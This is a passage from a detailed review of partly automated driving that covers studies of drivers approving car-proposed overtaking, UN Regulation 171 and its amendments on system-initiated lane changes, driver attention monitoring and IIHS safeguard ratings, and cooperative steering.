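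Holding the button did not significantly reduce the number of times the car had to step in, but it did make mistakes quicker to undo. People who cancelled by letting go did so a median of 0.12 seconds after their mistaken approval, compared with 2.04 seconds for those who had to tap again. The oncoming car was then 164 metres away for those who let go and 92 metres away for those who tapped. These figures come from only eight cancellations, but Walch and colleagues still recommend holding. The faster cancellation is plausible, because a startled person can lift a finger faster than she can find a button.

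The high error rate does not apply directly to a Level 2 car on a motorway. The researchers deliberately made the car follow only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle so that participants could see little, and several complained about it. The participants were also looking at letters on a screen, which a Level 2 driver must not do, and they may have relied on the car to prevent a collision. The experiment does show that people sometimes approve overtaking while another car is coming towards them. This behaviour looks much like habituation to permission prompts.

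A better view may help drivers decide whether to overtake. In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann gave 27 people a "Sneak Peek" function, which let them move the car sideways in a similar scenario to see past the vehicle ahead before they answered. They used it in 83.1% of trials, and all of them said it helped them decide. Use fell to 63.6% when the vehicle ahead was on the left of its lane and blocked more of the view, perhaps because they would have had to move further towards the oncoming lane. So many people will check the road before answering if the system makes it easy. Participants accepted 97.7% of the proposals, but that figure, like a computer user's approval rate, is a poor measure of how carefully they judged.

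| Study | Participants | Who starts and who steers | What the researchers measured | Evidence on awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madigan and colleagues | 29 | Driver starts; driver or car steers | Timing, vehicle control, preference | Inferred from timing and vehicle control |
| Walch and colleagues, 2018 | 16 | Car proposes, driver approves, car steers | Ease of use, workload, preference | None |
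| Walch and colleagues, 2019 | 32 | Car proposes, driver approves, car steers | Mistaken approvals, cancellations, glances, ease of use | Partial: glances, and approvals despite oncoming traffic |
| Pichen and colleagues | 27 | Car proposes, driver approves, car steers | Use of the function, acceptance, opinion | None |

None of these experiments included a car that overtook on its own initiative, so they cannot show that involving the driver keeps her better informed than leaving her out, which is the claim behind the institute's recommendation. They can still help a designer choose between ways of involving her.

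### What drivers say they want

*Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American drivers about automatic lane changing. They overwhelmingly preferred to initiate the lane change themselves rather than have the car do it, although the announcement gives no percentage. Most of those who favoured one or the other also wanted a version that required their hands on the wheel. More than half of all respondents said they would be at least somewhat likely to buy a car with some form of automatic lane changing if price were no issue, so they were not simply rejecting the technology.

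This result is compatible with the Leeds experiment, in which most drivers preferred the car to do the overtaking, because the car there moved only after the driver had pushed the indicator. Together, the two results suggest that many people want to choose when to overtake and are happy for the car to do the steering. The institute's researchers suspect that this arrangement lets drivers lose track of the traffic.

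Preferences are weak evidence about safety. Many respondents had probably never used the features the survey described, and people who use a system for a year may tire of its questions. According to Mueller, manufacturers often assume that drivers want as much technology as they can get, and the survey is more useful as evidence against that assumption. A car that asks before overtaking is unlikely to put off most buyers.

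### The case for letting the car decide

Human drivers are not very good at changing lanes. Madigan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 539,000 two-vehicle lane-change crashes in the United States in 1999, before cars could change lanes by themselves. A driver may forget to check the mirror, misjudge the speed of a car behind or miss one in her blind spot. Sensors can monitor the whole area around the car continuously, and a system that uses them well could avoid many of these errors.

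Traffic might also flow more smoothly if the car didn't wait for the driver's answer. A car that waits may have to slow down behind the lorry, which makes the drivers behind it slow down too. If it pulls out at the right moment, it can keep a steady speed. The participants in Leeds were content with an automated lane change whose path differed from their own, which Madigan and colleagues take as a sign that people would accept cars that drive more slowly or smoothly than they do. But none of these studies measured the effect on other traffic, and a car that pulls out to keep its speed steady may make another driver brake.

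The most damaging objection to confirmation is that it may add nothing. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the car wrongly judges the next lane to be clear once in every 1,000 proposals, and a driver who looks for herself fails to see the danger once in 20. If their errors are independent, a dangerous manoeuvre goes ahead only when both are wrong:

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

A driver who approves without looking leaves the rate at one in 1,000. If drivers look in a share *q* of cases, the rate is

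1/1,000 × (1 − *q* + *q*/20)

If drivers looked before confirming as rarely as the Ulm participants looked in the mirror (six cases out of 27), asking for confirmation would prevent only about a fifth of the dangerous manoeuvres. Drivers would be responsible for the rest because they had pressed the button.

The car's errors and the driver's are probably not independent. If heavy rain hides another vehicle from the camera, the driver may not see it in her mirror either. She may also take the question "Would you like to overtake?" to mean that the car has already found the lane clear, and so might check the gap less closely, as Layton and colleagues' pilots did with finished routes. This is a reason to prefer driver-initiated to driver-confirmed manoeuvres. A driver who decides to overtake without being prompted has had to form some view of the traffic, and the car can then make a separate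 check and refuse. None of the overtaking experiments compared these two arrangements, so the advantage remains a reasonable guess.

A car that initiates a manoeuvre can warn the driver first. The Department for Transport review describes a test-track study by Cramer and Klohr (2019) in which the car tilted its body slightly before changing lanes. Participants found the signal useful, and with the timing the researchers judged suitable, it started about four seconds before the lane change. An attentive driver could check a mirror and object in that time. The practical difference between announcing a lane change and requesting approval then depends on which more often makes the driver look, and on what happens when she is not paying attention. If she misses the signal, a car that only announces the lane change still pulls out, while one that requires her approval stays behind the lorry.

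Another objection to system-initiated manoeuvres applies however often drivers look. The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for it, so if the car pulls out on its own, she has to answer for a decision she did not make and may have had only a few seconds to stop. Manufacturers could meet this objection by accepting liability for manoeuvres their cars start, but they would then be moving beyond driver assistance.

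### What the UK review adds

The most recent review of the evidence is from March 2026. The Department for Transport commissioned it from the National Centre for Social Research to help regulate driver control assistance systems (DCAS), the United Nations term for the advanced Level 2 systems covered by UN Regulation 171. The researchers ran a rapid evidence assessment, a faster and less exhaustive form of systematic review. They searched academic databases for work in English with data from 2017 onwards and found 6,210 papers. A language model helped them discard 1,003, and they screened the rest themselves. Of the 102 papers that met their criteria, they chose 59 for quality and relevance, giving priority to studies on real roads. Thirty of the 59 used real-world driving and 21 used simulators. Twenty-seven came from the United States and only one, the Leeds overtaking experiment, came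 from the UK.

The researchers wanted to find out how drivers' understanding and attention differ between driver-initiated and system-initiated manoeuvres. They prioritised papers that could help answer this, but report no study that compared the two. They therefore take a balanced view of system-initiated manoeuvres, which may reduce driver errors but may also create new risks if drivers become more passive.

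They also warn policymakers against relying too heavily on existing Level 2 research for these newer systems. A car that starts manoeuvres by itself makes different demands on attention, and they call for dedicated studies on public roads and on closed tracks, where researchers can safely stage rare situations. This warning applies to both sides of the argument. The institute's researchers inferred from drivers who supervise steering and speed that drivers who also supervise overtaking would pay still less attention. That may well be right, but the review gives no direct evidence for it. Years of uneventful lane-keeping are equally weak evidence for a manufacturer's claim that drivers can supervise a car that overtakes without the driver's instruction.

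Because the main comparison is untested, the consequences of being wrong matter more. If regulators require cars to ask and the rule turns out to be unnecessary, drivers will have answered some needless questions and spent a few extra minutes behind lorries. If regulators let cars decide and drivers stop watching, cars could collide at motorway speed. That difference favours requiring the driver's input for now. The argument would be weaker if studies on real roads showed that lane changes started by the car caused fewer crashes than those started by drivers, because asking could then lead to more crashes as well as delays.

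Requiring only a button press would provide little of the benefit. Walch and colleagues recommend that the car ask early, stay further back so that the driver can see, and use driver monitoring to reject an approval from someone who has probably not checked the traffic. On a motorway, the car could ask while a lorry is still 200 metres ahead and accept a "yes" only after the driver has looked in the mirror on the side the car will move towards. The car would still have to check the lane itself before pulling out, because a camera can show that the driver looked in the mirror but not that she noticed a motorcycle in it.

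## What do the rules now let a car do without asking?

The rules on overtaking by partly automated cars in the European Union, Japan and Russia come largely from the United Nations. Governments draft them at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and participating countries recognise each other's approvals. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS) and took effect on 22 September 2024. Its original version had working rules only for lane changes that the driver commanded or approved.

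Two series of amendments have since extended it. Under the rules in force in early October 2026, a car may start a lane change by itself on a motorway while the driver keeps her hands on the wheel. Governments adopted a further series in June, which has not yet taken effect. It will let the car start lane changes on motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and on other roads while her hands are on the wheel.

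### Who decides, and who answers for it

The driver is responsible for every manoeuvre, whether the driver or the car starts it. Under Regulation 171, "only a driver is in charge and responsible for vehicle dynamic control", which includes steering, speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. A manoeuvre is any change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so both overtaking and turning at a junction count.

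| Type of manoeuvre | What has to happen first | Who looks after the traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it without a request from the system | The driver |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes it and the driver acknowledges the proposal | The system aims not to propose anything illegal |
| System-initiated | The system gives the driver enough notice to react | The system's design must follow national rules |

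The car must not start any of these manoeuvres if it has detected that the driver is disengaged or that a collision is likely. UNECE accepts that a system may fail to follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this. This safeguard is awkward for system-initiated manoeuvres because they may make drivers less involved.

The requirements for driver-confirmed manoeuvres match much of what the overtaking experiments suggest. The system must have a good reason to propose a manoeuvre and give the driver enough time to confirm it. If she doesn't respond, the car stays in its lane. After she confirms, the car must still check that the next lane is clear and that the reason still applies. If the lorry ahead has turned off, for example, the car must cancel the overtaking manoeuvre.

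However, the general rules for manoeuvres don't require the driver to look in a mirror. The car may have to tell her to check her mirrors, but it only has to establish that she is not disengaged. She can be looking at any area the manufacturer lists as relevant to driving. If she has looked away, she may count as engaged again after glancing back for a fifth of a second. Most of the Ulm participants approved overtaking without looking in the rear-view mirror, and they could have met this requirement by watching the road ahead.

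### What the car must tell the driver, and when

The system has to show whether it is active or on stand-by, and report any manoeuvre under way, any failure and any action it needs from the driver. It must also alert the driver when it reaches the limits of what it can handle, and beforehand if it detects them approaching. It has to announce driver-confirmed and system-initiated manoeuvres before they start. For system-initiated manoeuvres, the original text set a minimum of three seconds' notice "where possible".

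Three seconds gives a driver very little time to stop a system-initiated lane change. She has to notice the message, check the traffic and act, and the Ulm participants took about two and a half seconds just to press a button. A slow or distracted driver is unlikely to manage this in time. The car must also normally indicate for three seconds before it crosses the lane marking, so a car that gave only the minimum notice would warn its driver and the traffic behind at about the same moment.

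The regulation also sets deadlines for the car's responses when a driver looks away. The distances below assume a steady 120 km/h.

| Time looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask her to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell her to take over immediately | 433 m |
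| 18 seconds | Start bringing the car to a safe stop | 600 m |

A driver with six seconds to react to a stationary car could therefore spend five of them looking at her phone before the first warning. Mütze (2024), in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, describes five seconds as two and a half times what is considered safe. Manufacturers may warn sooner, since the rules set only the latest permitted times.

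Regulation 171 clears up some of the confusion that Kim and colleagues found about who is in control after a driver intervenes. If she brakes harder than the system, the system must stop controlling speed and may not resume until she takes a separate action. If she accelerates, it resumes speed control afterwards. If she steers, her input overrides the system's steering. But the rules on braking do not specify whether the car should keep steering, and the nine cars in that study differed on this. UNECE acknowledges the need for a common standard for displays, signals and methods of overriding, so that drivers can switch safely between makes, but leaves it to future work.

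### How large a gap the car needs

If a driver may not have checked the next lane, the car's own check matters more. Regulation 171 lets the car move over only if a vehicle approaching from behind could avoid it without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not emergency braking. The distance between them must also never fall below what the car itself covers in one second. If both speeds stay constant until the other driver brakes, the gap needed when the car starts to cross the line is

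closing speed × delay + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × 3) + own speed × 1 second

The delay allows for the other driver's reaction. It is 0.4 seconds if the car has had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second while drifting towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise.

Suppose the car has slowed to 80 km/h behind a lorry, and another car is approaching in the overtaking lane at 120 km/h. The closing speed is about 11 metres per second, so the car needs a gap of about 47 metres with the shorter delay and 58 metres with the longer one. If its sensors detect no vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. At 130 km/h, the sensors would need a range of about 60 metres behind the car for it to pull out.

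This rule protects against collisions, but it allows the car to force another vehicle to brake. For driver-confirmed lane changes, UNECE added that the system should aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all unless traffic makes it necessary. In the original version, the matching paragraph on system-initiated lane changes contained only the word "Reserved".

### From blank paragraphs to hands-free overtaking

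The original version of UN R171 mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres and set a notice period for them, but left out the detailed rules for carrying them out. In January 2025, the United Kingdom proposed removing the references to these manoeuvres to avoid misinterpretation, according to *UN R171* (2025) from GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations. Governments later voted 41 to none for a supplement that removed the references.

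The 01 series of amendments supplied the missing rules. It covers system-initiated manoeuvres and lets a system skip hands-on requests, which tell drivers to put their hands back on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The UN sent the text to governments on 26 March 2025. None objected within six months, and a United Nations notice (2025) confirms that the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025.

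The 02 series combines the two permissions and extends one of them to more roads. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) describes new requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres without hands-on requests on highways, and with hands on the wheel on other roads. These additions imply that the 01 series allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on highways and only with hands-on requests. A "highway" here is a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates opposing traffic, in practice mostly a motorway.

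| Version | Status in early October 2026 | On motorways | On other roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | In force since 22 September 2024 | The driver commands or confirms, with hands on the wheel | The same |
| 01 series | In force since 26 September 2025 | The car may start a manoeuvre, or let the driver take her hands off, but not both at once | The driver commands or confirms, with hands on the wheel |
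| 02 series | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | The car may start a manoeuvre while the driver's hands are off the wheel | The car may start a manoeuvre while her hands are on the wheel |

The UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed the draft 02 series in January 2026, and the countries bound by the underlying agreement adopted it at their June session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Those countries have six months from formal notification to object, so the amendments cannot take effect before late December 2026. January 2027 is more likely, since amendments from the March session had a provisional start date of 2 October. In the European Union, the text must also appear in the Official Journal.

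Governments still disagree about which roads the motorway rules should cover. One proposal would let systems operate at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. These roads would need at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no level junctions or crossings. The definition would include some dual carriageways that cyclists may use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reproduces a May discussion in which China's expert called the concept incompatible with his country's road classification and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. France's expert thought it was meant only for the 02 series. The working party nevertheless sent a version for the 01 series to a vote in November 2026.

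### The objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, opposes both hands-free driving and system-initiated lane changes at Level 2. Mütze, its automation specialist, objects to manoeuvres whose main purpose is comfort, but not to a car steering itself to a safe stop when the driver collapses. A driver can barely tell a Level 2 system that changes lanes by itself from a Level 3 system that does the same, but with Level 2 she is responsible for a crash. He considers this unfair because the car does nearly all the driving and leaves her to supervise, which driving lessons don't cover.

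He proposes that manufacturers instead build Level 3 systems, which take over responsibility while they are driving. Such systems already exist for motorways, so his argument is strongest there and weaker on city streets, where the 02 series will also let cars start manoeuvres.

Mütze also points out a problem with relying on supervision. He discusses a study which found that Tesla drivers did not overtrust Autopilot, apparently because it made mistakes often enough to keep them alert. The paper has since disappeared from its official channels, so it is weak evidence. But if its explanation is right, drivers will become less attentive as the system improves, and no regulator could require cars to fail regularly to keep them alert. Mütze wants governments to prohibit these features until scientists agree that they are safe.

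After the working party's vote, ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) noted that cameras can check where a driver is looking but not whether she is thinking about the road. It also objected that Europe has no central agency to record and investigate crashes involving these systems.

UNECE concedes much of this in the regulation's introduction, where it warns that drivers are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less, and that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether warnings, cameras and information for drivers are enough to control the risk than about whether it exists.

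Norway raised a similar concern at the January session, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Its representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that the new permissions might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's asked a similar question.

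The chair of the drafting group replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. That explains why there were so many amendments but doesn't answer the question, because a new permission also needs evidence, particularly when it builds on a system whose effects on drivers are uncertain. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from any delegation.

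### The case for the new rules

The European Commission asked EU governments to support the June package, which covered dozens of regulations as well as driver assistance. It argued that common rules would encourage technological progress, bring economies of scale and stop the European market from fragmenting. The proposal also describes the package as consistent with EU safety policy, but gives no evidence that system-initiated manoeuvres reduce crashes. The case is reasonable for common standards but weak for letting cars overtake without asking.

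CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, welcomed the original regulation as an improvement in both safety and automation. It has a commercial interest in the rules, but common requirements for warnings, sensors and tests are probably better than separate exemptions. In 2024, before the 01 series existed, the EU gave Ford and BMW such exemptions so that they could sell hands-free systems in Europe.

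The 02 series also includes safeguards, such as stricter driver monitoring and a requirement that manufacturers have a safety management system. Manufacturers will have to report serious crashes to the authorities that approved their cars and send them regular data. This partly answers ETSC's complaint but doesn't create the independent investigator it wants. The original definition of a "safety-critical occurrence" is a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar device. It doesn't cover near misses, such as when a car pulls out and another driver swerves just in time.

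### On the road in Germany, the United States and China

Mercedes-Benz has begun offering cars that change lanes without the driver's approval. Its Hands-free Assist and Proactive Lane Change work together on motorways at up to 130 km/h, according to Business Motoring's *Mercedes-Benz starts hands-free motorway driving rollout*. Earlier systems typically needed the driver to use the indicator. The rollout is starting in Munich, Stuttgart and California, and eligible cars and vans receive the functions through a software update.

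The 02 series will permit this combination of hands-free driving and unprompted lane changes. It is not yet in force, so the German rollout presumably has another legal basis, perhaps an exemption like those for Ford and BMW. A second Mercedes system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, helps with junctions and traffic lights as well as lane changes. Mercedes already sells it in China and is releasing it in Germany and the United States.

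Regulation 171 does not apply in the United States, where Tesla was selling cars that could change lanes without the driver initiating it years before the UN wrote rules for them. Manufacturers there must report crashes involving assisted driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can investigate and order recalls. This gives regulators better information after crashes than the UN system does, but the UN system requires manufacturers to get a car approved before selling it.

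China is also outside the UN agreement that provides for mutual recognition. It is drafting its own national standard for driver assistance while following the debate in Geneva. The United Kingdom helps write the UN rules.

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the same June session also produced global rules for fully automated driving, which officials expect to take effect in January 2027. The United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain all supported the rules. Assisted systems are not covered, so a manufacturer whose car can overtake by itself may still be able to choose between proving that the car can drive safely without supervision and selling it as an assistant that the driver must supervise.

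## Do attention monitoring and shared steering keep drivers engaged?

Regulation 171 forbids a car to start a lane change if it has detected that the driver is disengaged, so this safeguard depends on how well the car detects disengagement. To keep a driver engaged, manufacturers can monitor her for signs of inattention and warn her, or they can leave her part of the steering so that her attention drifts less. Researchers have recorded how drivers respond to warnings over weeks on real roads. The evidence for shared steering is more limited, and much of it comes from asking owners what they would do.

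### What sensors and cameras detect

No car on sale can measure a driver's attention directly, so manufacturers use the driver's hands and eyes as a proxy. Some steering wheels measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. A torque sensor misses a hand resting still on the wheel and registers a nudge from a knee as a hand. Touch sensors in the rim detect a still hand, but a driver can hold the wheel while daydreaming. Cameras track the direction of the head or, in some cars, the eyes. A camera that tracks only the head can miss a driver who faces the windscreen while reading a phone propped against the wheel.

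Monitoring also produces false alarms. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied people driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot system at the time relied on torque on the steering wheel to monitor drivers. In about half the cases where the car gave only its mildest reminder, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers could also stop the reminder by turning a scroll button on the wheel, because the system accepted this as evidence of attention.

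The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) recommends combining several measures of driver attention. A car could watch the driver with a camera, record small steering adjustments and time how quickly the driver responds to reminders. A driver who fooled one measure would still have to fool the others.

### From a reminder to a lockout

IIHS recommends that the car respond in stages when monitoring suggests that the driver's attention has drifted. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes the time limits that IIHS later set for its safeguard ratings. The table lists the recommended stages beside those limits.

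| Stage | What the car does | Latest time for full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows a brief visual reminder | No separate limit |
| 2 | Shows a more urgent one and adds sound or vibration | 10 seconds |
| 3 | Uses all three at once | 20 seconds, unless the car is already slowing |
| 4 | Adds pulses of the brakes and drops further back from the car ahead | No separate limit |
| 5 | Turns on the hazard lights and slows gradually to a stop | Starts within 35 seconds |
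| Afterwards | Locks the driver out of the system | For the rest of the drive |

The warnings start gently because a loud alarm could annoy an attentive driver or startle her into swerving. They then add sound and vibration because a driver looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen. The lockout is meant for drivers who deliberately ignore warnings. It should also apply to a driver who has received too many reminders, even if she responded to each one.

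Stopping in a live traffic lane is dangerous, so IIHS would prefer cars that can first move to the hard shoulder. But some systems in 2020 switched off after repeated warnings, which would leave nobody steering if the driver had collapsed.

The IIHS limits are looser than those in Regulation 171, which allows five seconds before a first warning and 18 before the start of a safe stop. At 120 km/h, a driver would travel 333 metres in the ten seconds that IIHS allows before a warning with sound or vibration.

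A separate European rule covers shorter lapses. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that all new cars sold in Europe must now have an advanced driver distraction warning system. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, which sets the technical requirements, the car must warn a driver who has been looking down, roughly towards her lap or the lower dashboard, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A car at 120 km/h travels 117 metres in 3.5 seconds, but a driver with six seconds to react to a stationary car would still have a chance to brake after the warning. The rule also applies when she is driving without automation.

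### What drivers learn from the warnings

Mueller and colleagues studied how people's behaviour changes as they get used to such warnings. They lent the Tesla to 14 people who had never used partial automation, trained them for 90 minutes, and recorded a month of ordinary driving. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings.

Autopilot first warned the driver silently, by flashing a blue light on the central screen next to an instruction to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. If she did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car usually added a tone, then more insistent tones. If she still didn't respond, it slowed down and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

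| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers learned to respond before the sound started. Around first-stage warnings, they also spent more time looking off the road and more time on activities unrelated to driving in week 4 than in week 1. When they took their hands off the wheel again after a warning, they did so about a second sooner than in week 1.

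Warnings did little to restore attention in the short term. In the ten seconds before a first-stage warning, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. This fell to 56% during the warning, because many looked at the screen, and rose to 74% in the ten seconds afterwards. The time they spent on unrelated activities fell only from 26% before the warning to 23% after it. The instruction on the screen was to turn the wheel slightly, and in most cases drivers did so. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that drivers will nudge the wheel if a system trains them to think that this is what paying attention means.

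Mueller and colleagues also see a benefit, because long lapses became rarer and crash risk generally rises with the length of a lapse. Multiplying their estimated warning rates by the estimated durations gives rough totals. Per 1,000 miles, time under any warning rose from about 16 minutes in week 1 to 17 in week 4, while time in warnings that went past the first stage fell from 66 seconds to 24. It is unknown whether that made anyone safer, since the researchers did not measure how attention changed over whole trips or what the lapses led to.

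One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the results depend heavily on that person. That driver was locked out less often as the month went on, which suggests that the penalty can work on someone who keeps ignoring milder warnings. But three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, and two of them tried within two seconds at least once. They may not have understood the message. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the warnings began, so a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of attention.

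The study included 14 drivers, 12 of them men. It had no comparison group without warnings, so it cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of growing used to the car. Tesla also updated the software during the study. A longer study might find that habits settle down after the first month, or that they get worse.

Attention also seemed to decline among drivers of another make. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study of people driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and steering. When they first received the car, they showed signs of disengagement about as often with automation as without it. After a month of using Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show such signs as at the start.

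*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* applied the same analysis to three more groups, of ten, ten and nine people. Drivers were much more likely to use a phone, eat or do similar things with Pilot Assist than without it. Some grew more distracted over the four weeks, but one group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, according to IIHS. The groups had different versions of the software, and the researchers could not tell whether this explained the differences between them. Drivers also choose when to switch automation on, and if they use it mostly on quiet roads, where a glance at a phone seems safe, then some of the extra distraction is due to the roads rather than the automation.

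### How cars score

For its ratings, IIHS tested whether cars have the safeguards it recommends. Its engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a phone-sized foam block in both hands to see whether the car detected that they could not quickly take the wheel.

None of the 14 systems passed every monitoring test. Ford's two came closest. They warned the driver immediately when the lens or face was covered, but did not detect a foam block in the driver's hand. Mercedes-Benz's system had no driver-facing camera. Lexus Teammate was the only system with an overall rating of "acceptable". When its test driver looked away while holding the foam block, it gave an audible warning after four seconds and began to slow down after 16. Seven systems did not combine two types of warning within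 15 seconds.

IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists the scores by category, and the table counts how many systems received each one.

| Safeguard | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Driver starts or confirms lane changes | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Steering that accepts corrections | 11 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

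Manufacturers did best where the car only had to avoid doing something, namely changing lanes unasked or switching off when the driver steered. They did worst at detecting whether the driver was paying attention. The same system could also be very good at one safeguard and bad at another. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet all the emergency requirements, but it scored poorly for driver monitoring and changed lanes without the driver's input.

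These results are getting old. In January 2026 the table still listed only the 14 systems from March 2024, and IIHS announced no new safeguard ratings between May and early October. The Tesla software predates a December 2023 recall. According to Claims Journal, Harkey said at the time that the institute would test the revised version, but the January table still showed the old one.

A high rating also doesn't prove that a system reduces crashes, because IIHS scores designs, not accident records. On its ratings page, IIHS describes partial automation as a convenience feature with no evidence of a safety benefit. Harkey was more hopeful in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (July 2026). He thought these systems could improve safety, but still worried that they would encourage distraction.

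### Sharing the steering

A driver about to pass a lorry that is drifting towards her lane may want to move half a metre to the left, within her lane, to give it room. In some cars this correction switches lane centring off, and she may have to turn it on again. In others, lane centring stays on but lets her steer, which researchers call cooperative steering.

IIHS recommended in 2020 that the steering wheel resist the driver very little near the centre of the lane and more firmly as the car approaches the edge of the road or an occupied lane. Drivers can then feel the system's small adjustments through their hands, including some too slight to see. Drivers whose hands are already on the wheel also tend to respond faster and with smaller corrections.

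The argument for switching the system off is that it makes clear who is steering. If the system stays on, a driver may think she has taken over completely and be surprised when it moves the wheel. This concern is reasonable because people are bad at predicting what a car will do after they intervene.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, looked for a link between these designs and drivers' readiness to act. They surveyed 1,260 American owners who regularly used one of four systems. When the driver made small steering corrections, Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped steering. Each owner watched three videos filmed from a car of the same make. The first showed an empty road. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer touching the lane line, and in the third, the pickup and trailer had just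 been weaving in and out of their lane. The table shows how many owners said they would have no hands on the wheel.

| Owners | During small corrections | Extended hands-free driving | Empty road | Pickup on the line | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Stays on | Not allowed | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Tesla | Stops steering | Not allowed | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Ford | Stays on | Allowed on some roads | 11% | 7% | 7% |
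| General Motors | Stops steering | Allowed on some roads | 9% | 10% | 11% |

After adjusting for how often people usually drove hands-free, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the others to go hands-free beside the steady pickup (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%) and 48% less likely beside the weaving one (22% to 67%). The groups did not differ significantly on the empty road. The estimates are imprecise, and they are relative. Most people in every group would have held the wheel, and about 5% of cooperative owners and 10% of the others would have gone hands-free.

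Owners described what they would do, which may differ from what they do on the road. But they were willing to admit to bad habits, since about two-thirds or more of each group reported driving with both hands off the wheel at least sometimes. If everyone exaggerated their caution equally, the gap between the groups would remain, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

The effect of brand is harder to separate from the effect of steering, because the 1,260 owners represent only four designs, and Tesla, Ford, Nissan and General Motors also differ in their warnings, displays and advertising. One check is to compare systems with the same official policy on hands-free driving. Nissan owners were less likely than Tesla owners to go hands-free beside the pickup, and Ford owners were less likely than General Motors owners, as one would expect if the steering matters. But the gap between Ford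 and General Motors is only three or four percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

Buyers may also have differed before they chose their cars. Someone who enjoys driving might prefer a car that lets her steer, and would probably keep her hands on the wheel in any car. Adjusting for people's usual hands-free habits accounts for some of these differences, but not for differences in temperament that appear only when the road looks dangerous. Ford owners were also about twice as likely as General Motors owners to drive hands-free all the time, even though Ford's system accepts steering corrections, which is evidence against a simple effect of design.

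Most owners in every group thought their system stayed on when they steered, including the Tesla and General Motors owners, who were wrong. This weakens the case for systems that switch off when the driver steers, because most of their owners did not know that they do. It also means that knowledge of the design cannot explain why owners' answers differed. Mueller suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that people may become reluctant to steer because switching the system back on is a nuisance, whether or not they could describe how it works. This is plausible but untested. A manufacturer could test it by randomly assigning drivers to one of two versions of the software in the same model of car.

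Even if the effect is real, it might be small. Two-thirds or more of each group preferred to let the system handle the steering, and a driver on a straight motorway has few corrections to make. Staying on when the driver steers is also not enough, because some systems that do so resist so strongly that owners complain of fighting them. IIHS had recommended cooperative steering before it paid for this survey, so an independent study would be valuable. For now, cooperative steering seems worth having because it lets drivers steer without switching the system off, but it does not replace attention monitoring.

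### Fatal crashes and recalls

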